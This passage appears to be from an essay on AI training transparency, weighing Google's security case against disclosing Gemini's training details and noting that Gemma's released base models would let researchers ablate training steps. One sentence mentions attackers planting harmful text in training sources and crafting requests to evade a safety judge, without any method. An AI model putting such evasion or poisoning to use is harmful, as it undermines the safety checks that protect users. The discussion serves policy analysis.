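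Google also cites security, arguing in the *Google Transparency Report* that detailed information about training data would help attackers plant harmful text in sources Google uses or recover private information from the model. This worry is reasonable for data, and it may extend to the exact rubric of a safety judge, which could help someone write requests that evade the judge. It hardly applies to disclosing that a team averaged its reward models, and Google has published details of its training against prompt injection even though these are of obvious interest to attackers.

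Even with a full list of Gemini's methods, outsiders could not rerun the training or test which step caused a behaviour, because they don't have the pre-trained model, the data or any intermediate checkpoints. They would mainly learn which methods deserve more research.

Google releases Gemma's pre-trained models, unlike Gemini's. A university group with enough computing power could apply a published recipe to Gemma 4's base model, leave out one step at a time and compare the results with Google's chat model. Google also gives that chat model away, so it has less to protect.
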